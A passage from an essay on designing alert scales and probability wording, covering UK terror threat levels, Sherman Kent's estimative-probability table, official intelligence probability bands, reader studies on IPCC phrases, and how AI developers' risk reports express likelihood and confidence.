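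The committee also concluded that the change probably had not affected the chances of stopping the attack. Security on the Underground depended on a separate level for land transport, which had been at "substantial" for some time and stayed there. Transport companies were not told about the national change, and London's police said it made no material difference to how they deployed officers. Much of this evidence came from the officials whose work was in question, but the unchanged transport level was a matter of record.

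The committee doubted the value of a scale whose levels could change "with little or no practical effect", and the American colours had the same fault.

The scale also had no way to show how much the analysts could not see. JTAC had judged that no group had both the current intent and the capability to attack Britain. The written definition of "substantial" required such a group, so strictly the level should have fallen further. JTAC kept it at "substantial" because it was uneasy about extremist networks that might turn to violence quickly. The unease was justified, but a reader who knew only the definitions could not have known about it.

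The committee recommended a standard way of showing the limits of the intelligence behind each level, so that a lack of known plots would not reassure people too much. Charles Clarke, the Home Secretary, doubted this would work, telling the committee that it was very difficult to build a system that prompts action on "intelligence we do not have". He was right that a level cannot be based on what is unknown, since it would then never come down. Stating confidence separately from the level avoids this problem. In May 2005, an accurate alert could have read "Substantial; no known plot; many networks not fully investigated", and each site could have decided how much weight to give the uninvestigated networks.

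Even a short, complete statement can lose its caveat when it is reported. After someone leaked JTAC's summary to the *New York Times*, the coverage focused on its statement that no group had both intent and capability, and gave little attention to its reminder that an attack "might well be mounted without warning". The committee wanted the public to know more about the system, and the government began publishing the national level on 1 August 2006.

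After the bombings, JTAC raised the level to "critical", the top of the scale. It lowered the level on 21 July, hours before a second group of bombers tried and failed to set off their devices, and raised it again at once, according to The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered*. Officials had now lowered the level shortly before an attack twice in eight weeks. A threat level is an estimate of likelihood, and unlikely things happen, so neither sequence proves that the decision was wrong, but anyone who has lived through it will hesitate to lower a level again.

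### Who moves it, and when it expires

The rules should state in advance who sets the level. In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the level for international terrorism and informs ministers afterwards. In the United States, the homeland security secretary, a political appointee, decides in consultation with other agencies. The British arrangement makes it harder for a government to time an alert to suit itself, and gives opponents less reason to suspect that it has.

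Raising and lowering a level should also require different evidence. A single credible report can justify raising a level, but analysts should lower it only after resolving the particular concerns that led them to raise it. JTAC worked roughly this way in 2005. It had known of no credible plot since the previous November, but kept the level up for another six months while it checked the remaining leads.

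The threshold for lowering the alert level should be below the one for raising it. Suppose the estimated chance of an attack is 4, 6, 4, 6 and 4 per cent over five weeks. With a single threshold at 5 per cent, the level changes four times. If the level goes up when the estimate passes 5 per cent and comes down only when the estimate drops below 3 per cent, it changes once. A thermostat has a similar gap so that the boiler does not switch on and off every minute.

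The cost-loss rule can help set the size of the gap between the thresholds. At 4 per cent, keeping a precaution in place for another week costs 1 and saves 0.8 on average, a net loss of 0.2. If standing guards down and calling them back costs 0.5, waiting is worthwhile for up to two and a half weeks. Beyond that, it would have been cheaper to lower the level at the start, even at the risk of having to raise it again. The gap therefore needs a time limit, or the level could stay at orange for years.

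An expiry date limits how long an alert can last, and the Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Process* (2011) requires one for every alert in the system that replaced the colour-coded levels. According to Security Debrief's summary, the task force on the colour-coded system said that "the escalators need to run both ways", meaning that alert levels should come down as well as go up.

British threat levels are reviewed regularly but have no expiry date, according to ProtectUK, the counter-terrorism police's advice service. They do come down. Sky News' *How the UK's terror threat levels work* (2026) lists a return from "critical" to "severe" a few days after the Parsons Green train bombing in September 2017, a drop to "substantial" in November 2019, a rise to "severe" in November 2021 and another drop three months later. JTAC raised the level to "severe" again on 30 April 2026, after a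 stabbing in Golders Green in north London and a longer rise in the threat from individuals and small groups, according to the UK Government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026). The banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026) shows that the level was still "severe" in late September.

An expiry date can become a formality. When the Department of Homeland Security replaced an expiring bulletin in November 2016, it wrote that its basic assessment had not changed since June. A renewal is meaningful only if the person requesting it has to produce evidence from after the last one. Regular reviews by an independent body seem to be enough for the middle levels, but an automatic end date is worth the trouble at the top level, where the required overtime and closures add up every day.

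### Abilities that do not recede

Alert levels for volcanoes and terrorism can return to baseline when a volcano goes quiet or police arrest the plotters. But once a developer has built a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, its next model will probably be able to do so too, and in time so will its competitors' models. Ratings on a fixed capability scale can therefore only rise. Eventually every new model is rated "High", and the word is as uninformative as orange was at Kilauea, even though every rating is correct.

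When a scale no longer distinguishes between new models, it is safer to add a level at the top and leave the existing definitions alone than to re-base the scale. Re-basing means moving the thresholds up every year or two so that the top level stays rare. This lets the scale distinguish between new models again, but a model rated "High" in 2025 might rate "Low" in 2027 with the same ability to help a poisoner. Readers would reasonably conclude that the danger had passed. A developer could also re-base to escape a safeguard that it found expensive.

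Alternatively, the developer can issue an alert only when a model first shows a new dangerous ability, and let the alert expire once the agencies concerned have prepared for it. These alerts would be rare, and each would give somebody a specific job. But they could miss gradual progress. If every model is 10 per cent better than the last, no single step seems significant, yet eight steps more than double the ability. The developer should therefore compare each new model with the one that prompted the last alert. The capability record also has to stay public, so that people who arrive after an alert has expired can look up the abilities that are now standard.

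The third possibility is to base alerts on unmitigated risk, the danger that remains after safeguards and outside defences. The alert level can then fall, for instance when a developer improves its filters or hospitals stock a vaccine. Caputo and colleagues propose something close to this, with tiers that reflect expected harm. Developers would classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after release, and public bodies such as AI safety institutes would supply the facts about attackers and defences that developers lack.

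Unmitigated risk is closest to what a health ministry wants to know, but hardest to measure. The estimate depends on safeguards being in place, and Anthropic's filters for contractors were not in place. Expected harm also combines likelihood with severity, as the Torino scale does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field, and many of the problems it lists concern how to estimate likelihood and severity.

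For now, alerting on change is the best choice for outsiders, because developers can already make the comparison between models that it requires. A separate rating of unmitigated risk, with a statement of confidence, could accompany these alerts and replace them as measurement improves.

### When developers rate themselves

All of these remedies still require someone to do the rating, and at present that is mostly the developer. The specialists Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

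Under the cost-loss rule, the problem can arise even when a company is honest. Suppose that delaying a model to add safeguards costs its developer 1 and that the safeguards would spare society a loss of 20. Society's threshold is then 5 per cent. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, it avoids a loss of 2, and its own threshold is 50 per cent. A model with one positive test, and so a 27 per cent chance of being dangerous, falls between the two thresholds. An honest company that considered only its own costs and losses would release the model without the safeguards, even though the public would want them added first.

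Governments have the opposite bias, toward setting thresholds too low, because officials fear blame. The same fear kept the United States from going below yellow. The specialists in the survey wanted neither companies nor governments to set thresholds alone. Their views are weaker evidence than a trial would be, and they were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea, though some said they doubted it.

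A developer can also influence the result after the thresholds are fixed, by choosing how to combine the test results. Requiring two positive results instead of one nearly doubles the misses, and either rule can be defended. Someone outside the company should therefore write down the thresholds, the tests and the rule for combining results before any results come in. The developer would still run many of the tests, because it has the model and the records.

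Most of the specialists agreed that a company should disclose publicly when it crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should have to do. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the disclosure, since it helps only if they can. METR has shown that an outside reviewer can read a developer's private evidence and publish a dissenting view. However, it did so with Anthropic's permission, and a developer can withdraw permission after an unwelcome finding.

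## Putting likelihood into words: the intelligence agencies' record

After setting a threshold, a designer still has to tell readers how likely the danger is, and most warnings do this in words. A verbal probability is a word or phrase that states a likelihood, such as "unlikely", and its probability band is the range of percentages it covers. American intelligence analysts have argued for more than seventy years about whether the words need bands, and the argument began with an estimate about Yugoslavia.

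### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet Union and its allies would attack Yugoslavia that year, and concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had overseen the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recounts the exchange in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

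Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent. They had all approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely, and a score of specialists and an interagency committee may have done the same. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

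A committee can easily agree on a vague phrase, because a member who thinks the likelihood is 20 per cent and one who thinks it is 80 can both accept it. But the reader can't tell which likelihood is meant. If a precaution was worth taking only if the likelihood was above 50 per cent, an official would have taken it on one board member's estimate and not on another's.

### Kent's table, and the poets

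Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, started with the word "possible", which covers every chance between impossible and certain. In a ten-horse race, Kent wrote, any horse could win, "even the one with three legs". He wanted analysts to keep "possible" for important events whose chances they could not estimate, as a signal to make contingency plans. He added that readers would stop noticing the signal if analysts used it for trivial matters. He also wanted them never to modify the word, as in "serious possibility" or "barely possible", which hint at odds without stating them.

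For events whose chances analysts could estimate, the two men wanted a table. Their first attempt began with eleven phrases, to which they attached odds. They soon gave it up, because the evidence did not support such fine distinctions and a reader could not have recovered them from the words anyway. The second attempt began with the numbers and had five grades:

| Phrase | Chance of the event | Band |
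|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The table has no phrase for a 15 per cent chance. Kent also departed from it slightly, in an article about consistent usage. The table puts "probably not" at 30 per cent, and he lists "unlikely" as a synonym, but his note to readers explains "unlikely" as about one chance in four. Both figures fall inside the band for "probably not".

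Kent also noticed a fault that matters more for warnings. A 30 per cent chance of something terrible deserves a good deal of attention, yet an analyst who follows the table has to call it "improbable", which suggests that the reader can ignore it. Kent thought a few extra words would solve this, but a percentage would solve it in fewer.

Some colleagues pinned the table to their walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets liked expressions such as "may well", which suggested some likelihood when the evidence could not support "probably". Kent considered this fudging. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, so an analyst can choose a word carefully from the table and still reach people who have never looked at it. Kent conceded this, adding, "I am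 not reconciled; I deplore it." But the argument applies only to words used without their numbers, because a reader who has never seen the table can still understand "probable (about 75 per cent)".

### What the analysts meant

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, reports a test of how far the analysts agreed. Wark asked what percentage each of 41 expressions meant, and 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers replied. He counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 per cent of the replies fell within 10 percentage points of the most common answer and fewer than a fifth of respondents rejected the question. Only 16 of the 41 expressions passed.

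| Expression | Commonest answer, analysts | Within 10 points of it | Commonest answer, policy officers | Within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

Thirteen years after the Yugoslavia estimate, "serious possibility" still had no agreed meaning. Analysts agreed most on plain words near the ends and in the upper middle of the scale, though Wark generously counted two people as agreeing even if they differed by 20 points. They took "unlikely" to mean 10 to 30 per cent, while Kent's table gave 20 to 40, so a writer who followed Kent would have sounded more reassuring to colleagues than he intended.

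Wark's survey was informal, and he suspected that people who disliked putting numbers on words had not replied. His respondents also read such phrases as part of their jobs, so experiments with the general public are a harder test.

### The standards now in force

The United States and Britain have since adopted official bands. The American bands are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies. The directive's text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ODNI has amended and still lists in *Intelligence Community Directives*. The British bands, called the probability yardstick, are in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

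| American terms | Band | British term | Band (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40 to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
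| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95 to below 100% |

The two scales look alike but can give the same probability different labels. An American analyst would call a 42 per cent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility". Kent would have objected to the British phrase because it puts an adjective in front of "possibility", as the Yugoslavia estimate did. The phrase now has a defined probability range, but a reader who sees it in a news report without the yardstick still has to guess what it means, as the Policy Planning Staff did in 1951.

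The American bands share endpoints, so a 20 per cent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who arrives at 22 per cent has to choose between the bands above and below. The gaps are reasonable for judgements about foreign governments, since nobody can tell a 22 per cent chance of a coup from a 25 per cent one. They suit calculated probabilities less well. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth can pass through 7 per cent, for which the British yardstick has no term. It also has no term for an even chance.

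The British government prefers words to figures such as "55 per cent" because most intelligence judgements have no quantitative data behind them, and a figure looks more precise than it is. But a range such as Kent's "75 per cent, give or take about 12" is no more precise than the word "probable". Printing the range next to the word therefore adds no false precision, and British assessments can include the yardstick to show readers the ranges.

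Probability bands also need a stated time period. At Britain's "severe" terrorism level, an attack is highly likely. A reader who applied the yardstick would take that to mean a chance of 80 to 90 per cent, but the definition does not specify whether the chance is for this week or this year.

### Likelihood and confidence

If an ordinary coin has come up heads about half the time in a thousand tosses and a bent coin has never been tossed, the sensible estimate for heads is 50 per cent for both. Ten more tosses would barely change the estimate for the ordinary coin, but ten tosses of the bent coin could change its estimate a great deal. The two estimates give the same likelihood with different levels of confidence. Stating the confidence helps the reader judge how far an estimate might move and whether more evidence is worth gathering.

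British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also add a sentence on what remains uncertain. ODNI also requires American analysts to explain both likelihood and confidence, but forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

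A warning that puts confidence and likelihood in the same sentence can be misread. An invented example is "We have low confidence that an attack on the port is likely." One harbourmaster reads "low" and "attack" together, concludes that an attack is improbable, and sends the extra guards home. Another correctly understands that the analyst thinks an attack is likely but has little evidence, and keeps the guards. The analyst should have written: "An attack on the port is likely (55 to 80 per cent). Our confidence in this is low, because it depends on one source we have not been able to check."

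Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion. In a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, found that guidance since 2007 had repeatedly failed to settle what the confidence levels meant. Agencies used different criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Part of the trouble is that the same evidence determines both likelihood and confidence. The researchers give the example of a judgement, made with low confidence, that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow. They call this nonsensical, since weak evidence could not justify a likelihood above 95 per cent.

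The combination can make sense at the other end of the scale. Someone who knows nothing about two neighbouring countries can still say that an invasion tomorrow is very unlikely, because invasions are rare. That estimate rests on the base rate, and a warning should state this so that readers know the estimate did not come from watching the border.

### Who made analysts keep to the words

Kent never got an official vocabulary for likelihood. He asked who could have told a CIA director chairing the final meeting that a phrase the director had just written was not permissible. Synonyms multiplied, "we believe" became a way of saying "probably", and other offices had their own definitions. Photo-interpreters, for example, used "possible" to mean roughly what Kent meant by "probable".

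Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined 50 words expressing likelihood in the main judgements of American estimates from the 1950s until after the attacks of September 2001. The most common was "will", with more than 700 uses. In Wark's survey, over 90 per cent of respondents had put "will" at 90 to 100 per cent, which is more certainty than an analyst can usually have about the future. Kesselman concluded that usage had never been consistent. She counted words, so her results cannot show whether analysts who wrote "probable" had 75 per cent in mind, or whether events happened as often as the words implied.

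The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, came closest to enforcing Kent's scheme. Marchio (2014) reports in *"If the Weatherman Can..."* that Daniel Graham, the agency's director in the mid-1970s, had Kent's table printed inside the cover of its estimates. Graham had worked under Kent. In January 1976 the DIA went further by putting percentages on judgements in some of its reports, along with the letters A, B or C to show the analyst's confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages but few liked the letters, so the DIA kept the percentages and dropped the letters.

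The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio could not establish exactly why they ended, but the officials who had pushed for them had left by then. In a separate study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, nobody mentioned the numbers as an example to follow. This does not quite contradict the DIA's survey, because only one reader in six replied to it, and those were probably the keenest. Some analysts worried about false precision. One analyst who had written the reports told Marchio that training was sometimes poor and that the agency did not consistently track whether its judgements had proved accurate. Without that record, analysts could not learn how often the events they rated 70 per cent likely actually happened.

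Compliance with ICD 203, the current American directive, is hard to judge. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a "tiny percentage" used the directive's scale. The analyst blames its seven grades and proposes four. But the analyst also describes colleagues who constantly wrote "likely" and "unlikely", which are terms from the directive. They left out the percentage ranges, so nobody could tell whether they were using the official meanings. The analyst also defines "quite unlikely" as less than 30 per cent, although the directive's "unlikely" runs up to 45.

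Britain's yardstick has had steadier support. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and used its vocabulary in its Twitter updates on the war in Ukraine. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* makes using the yardstick part of the job for analysts in every department. This requirement does not show how often analysts use it, but it stays in place when an enthusiastic director leaves. An alert scale needs a similar standing requirement, with an editor who has the authority to send back any draft, including the chief executive's, that contains an undefined phrase.

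### The same test for AI risk reports

Developers' risk reports are the nearest thing AI has to intelligence estimates, since officials and the public read them to find out how worried to be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates four dangers in its summary, mostly in the kind of wording Kent's poets used. The table also includes two phrases from the report's discussion of sabotage and one from the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

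| Phrase | Where | Subject | Defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very low" | Anthropic | Automated research | No percentage beside it |
| "Very low but not negligible" | Anthropic | Sabotage by a model; known chemical and biological weapons | No percentage beside it |
| "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | No percentage beside it |
| "Highly plausible" | Anthropic | Serious sabotage, if models did skilled work with little oversight | By an example, without a figure |
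| "Very large increase" | Anthropic | Effect of sabotage on the chance of a global catastrophe | Yes: at least 50 per cent, in proportion |
| "Deeply uncertain" | *International AI Safety Report* | The overall course of AI | Not a likelihood |

The only defined phrase, "very large increase", means that the chance of a catastrophe is at least 1.5 times what it would otherwise be. A chance of 1 per cent would become at least 1.5 per cent, and a chance of 10 per cent would become at least 15 per cent. A reader who is not given the starting figure cannot tell how likely the catastrophe is.

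The ratings are also less precise than an intelligence analyst's "unlikely", because they describe risk and not likelihood alone. Anthropic assesses both the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer behaved as it does, but the summary has only one phrase for each danger. Below the table, Anthropic describes all four risks as "low", and so drops the distinction between "low" and "very low".

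Outsiders cannot tell what small changes in the wording of a risk level mean. In its first report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". By February 2026 it had dropped "completely", which may have reflected slightly more worry or only a stylistic edit. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the documentation for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary had mistakenly called the alignment risk "low" when a later section called it "very low". Seven weeks later, in August, the company raised the risk to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders have no way to tell how much more danger "low" represents than "very low".

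Anthropic handles confidence better. Its rating for new weapons states the uncertainty separately. In August it rated the risk from automated research as low but reported less confidence than before, as Webull noted, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. An official can infer from this that the next rating could change a lot.

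METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support the rating of "very low". This criticism concerns the evidence for the rating, and METR could make it without believing that the risk was high. If Anthropic had published a likelihood and a confidence level separately, readers could have seen at once which one METR was disputing.

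"Cannot rule out" causes a different confusion. From 2005, American national estimates included a box explaining their vocabulary, which Marchio reproduces. The phrase referred to an improbable event serious enough to mention. A former intelligence official who reads that an AI developer cannot rule out its model helping with a biological weapon may therefore take this to mean "improbable", when the developer means "we don't know, and it may well be true".

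The *International AI Safety Report* has a further difficulty because it represents more than 100 experts. It cautions that experts' views on the chance of AI systems escaping human control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This is more honest than a phrase like "serious possibility", which everyone could have signed despite disagreeing. But "vary widely" could describe estimates from 1 to 5 per cent or from 1 to 50 per cent, which pose different problems for a planner. Publishing the range of estimates would show which applies.

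AI developers could not adopt the intelligence agencies' bands unchanged, because neither scale divides the range below 5 per cent. A 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe calls for a very different response from a 0.004 per cent chance, yet both fall in the bottom band. All of Anthropic's ratings might fall there too. Developers would need further bands below 5 per cent, perhaps each a tenth of the one above, and would have to state the event and period each rating covers. A rating with invented figures could read: "Chance that sabotage by our models leads to a catastrophe in the next year: 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Confidence: low, because our hardest tests no longer separate one model from the next."

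The poets would call that bogus precision, and for some dangers they would be right, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate. Under Kent's rule, a developer that cannot put even a wide band on an important danger should write that the danger is possible and that it cannot estimate the chance, without calling the chance "very low".

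## What readers understand by words, numbers and colours

An official band fixes what the sender means by a phrase, but readers may still understand something else. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly with phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Like the intelligence agencies, the IPCC assigns bands to its phrases.

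Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the percentage they thought the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest percentages that would fit. One group saw only the sentences. Another could click a button to open the IPCC's table showing the range of percentages for each probability phrase. Two more groups saw a range printed beside each phrase.

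| Phrase | IPCC's band | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers who were not shown the numerical ranges interpreted the extreme phrases as less extreme than intended. Their median for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the top of the intended range, and a quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 per cent. Double negatives probably caused part of the error. Half of the sentences containing "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in "very unlikely that hot extremes" will not become more frequent, and a reader who lost track of the negatives would have chosen a probability at the wrong end of the scale.

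The pattern also appeared in a much larger follow-up, published in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the phrase also brought readings in different languages closer together, which matters for any scale that several countries share.

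### Definitions that readers have to look up

Most organisations that define their probability phrases put the definitions in a separate table. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested that practice on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, using the official US intelligence probability ranges. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats: the phrase alone, the phrase with a link to the table, the phrase with a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, or the phrase followed by its range in brackets.

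Each answer was scored by how much the reader's range overlapped the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20 per cent. If a reader answers 1 to 15 per cent, the two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 53 per cent. The average overlap was 32 per cent for the phrase alone, 39 with the link, 40 with the pop-up box and 66 with the brackets.

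Only 47 per cent of the people with the link ever opened the table, and they opened it for about two statements in eight, so for most statements they relied on memory or on their own sense of the word. Overlap among them was still only 44 per cent. In the 2014 study, readers had clicked about one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues also counted how often a reader's single best estimate fell inside the official band, which allows a comparison with two of the IPCC studies:

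| Study | Phrase alone | Table available | Range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC phrases, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| IPCC phrases, 2014 | Not tested | 27% | 40% |
| US intelligence phrases, 2019 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

Printing the range consistently helped readers, but they did far worse with the IPCC's phrases in every format. The IPCC's bands overlap, so an event with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and they give only one end of the range. Other experiments have found that readers place "unlikely" more accurately when they see "0–33%" than when they see "<33%", so a designer should print both ends.

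### Bands built from readers' own usage

If readers will not adopt the official meanings of probability phrases, officials could redefine the phrases to match how readers understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) developed a method for this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each of eleven percentages (0, 10, 20 and so on) could replace a phrase. The average ratings for each phrase form a curve, peaking at the percentage that fits best. The boundary between two neighbouring phrases goes where their curves cross, because readers find both phrases equally apt there.

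The researchers then checked the new bands against the judgements of 27 British analysts. On average, the new bands contained 79 per cent of those judgements, compared with 53 per cent for the American official bands and 56 per cent for the British ones of the time. The same approach worked for the public. Bands built from Americans' answers contained 50 per cent of British readings of IPCC sentences and 45 per cent of Australian ones, compared with 27 and 25 per cent for the IPCC's own bands.

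Some of that gain comes from using a wider band. The new band for "very likely" runs from 75 to 100 per cent, two and a half times as wide as the IPCC's 90 to 100, so it will include more answers however readers interpret the phrase. The new band for "likely" starts at 40 per cent, so a forecaster who used it could call an event likely when its chance of happening was below 50 per cent.

Words at the bottom of the scale cause more difficulty. On average, the Canadian analysts thought 23 per cent best fitted "remote chance" and the British analysts 17 per cent, although the American band is 1 to 5 per cent. The Canadians' curves for "remote chance" and "very unlikely" were practically identical. Health researchers have found that patients also read such words as meaning a higher risk than intended. In the studies pooled by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities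 in Health*, a systematic review, people took "rare" to mean a 10 per cent risk on average, but European medicine leaflets use it for side effects that affect at most one patient in a thousand.

Ordinary usage seems to have no phrase for a 2 per cent chance, let alone a 0.01 per cent one. Assigning phrases to probability ranges based on how readers use them works for weather and politics, where most of the probabilities that matter lie between 10 and 90 per cent. A scale for catastrophes has to give the probability as a number, because it must cover much smaller chances.

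### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases that readers take to mean nearly the same probability can lead them to think of opposite reasons. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants in all. In one, 481 UK residents chose an ending for "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because ..." or "There is a small possibility that the area will be flooded, because ..." After "unlikely", 97 per cent chose a reason against a flood, such as "it is far from the river", rather than a reason for one, such as "it is close to the river". After "a small possibility", only 20 per cent chose the reason against. Yet participants put the probability at 24 per cent for "unlikely" and 19 per cent for "a small possibility".

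Readers also drew conclusions about the experts. In another experiment, 802 people were each told that the IPCC had made one of four statements about global warming of 3 °C, then asked how many climate scientists in a hundred would agree.

| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, of 100 | Readers who thought of it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
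| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The percentage range had a similar effect to "a small probability", which is another reason to print the range. Rewording the statement to say that the opposite is likely did not help.

The effect of the wording on what people do is less certain. In this experiment, the four groups were equally worried about the projection. In a later one with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". Evacuating in a game has no real consequences, but all the differences that did appear favour the positive wording for warnings. "Unlikely"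 is still the better word when a sender wants people to stop worrying, for example when an alert ends.

### When the outcome is grave

Readers take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes something terrible. Psychologists call this the severity effect. In one experiment, people read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Those who learned that it would submerge an island gave it a higher percentage than those who learned that high cliffs protected the island. A plausible reason is that underestimating the risk of losing an island is worse than overestimating it.

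Severity also affects the sender's choice of words. According to *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains* (Harris, Kau and Liefgreen, 2024), people who translate a percentage into words choose stronger words for severe outcomes. Weather forecasters in some Southeast Asian countries, but not others, also chose a higher likelihood category for severe damage than for minor damage with the same stated probability. If the sender chooses a stronger phrase because the outcome is severe, and the reader then interprets that phrase as a higher probability for the same reason, the probability is raised twice.

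Readers who see a catastrophe described as "unlikely" will probably overestimate its chance if asked for a percentage, but if not asked, they tend to think of reasons why it will not happen. Some even treat "unlikely" as a word for things that never occur. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people most often associated the word with outcomes that had no chance of occurring. An official could therefore tell a survey that an AI-assisted epidemic has a 25 per cent chance of happening and still not budget for it, when the experts had meant one chance in a thousand and wanted it in the budget.

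The order of word and number affects how readers interpret a probability. The guidance reports an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, readers still tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the edge of what was possible. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. Most of the evidence for printing ranges comes from formats with the word first, so "1 to 5 per cent (very unlikely)" may do better than those results suggest. Numbers reduce the severity effect but do not remove it, because readers also interpret a plain percentage as higher when the outcome is grave.

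### The case against numbers

Numerical ranges can answer the objection, raised by the analysts Sherman Kent called "poets", that numbers look too precise. In a 2009 study, Budescu and colleagues gave one group of readers narrower ranges than the IPCC's. For "very likely", its members gave a range 11 percentage points wide on average, compared with 23 points among readers who saw the IPCC's full band. Readers evidently adjust to the width of a range, so a sender with poor evidence can print "5 to 40 per cent" and expect people to see that the estimate is vague.

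Analysts may also dislike numbers because numbers make their mistakes easier to see. Ho and colleagues see the same motive in law, where people explain "reasonable doubt" with other vague phrases such as "firmly convinced", partly because a figure like 90 per cent would make them more accountable. The worry is understandable, but it isn't a reason for readers to prefer words.

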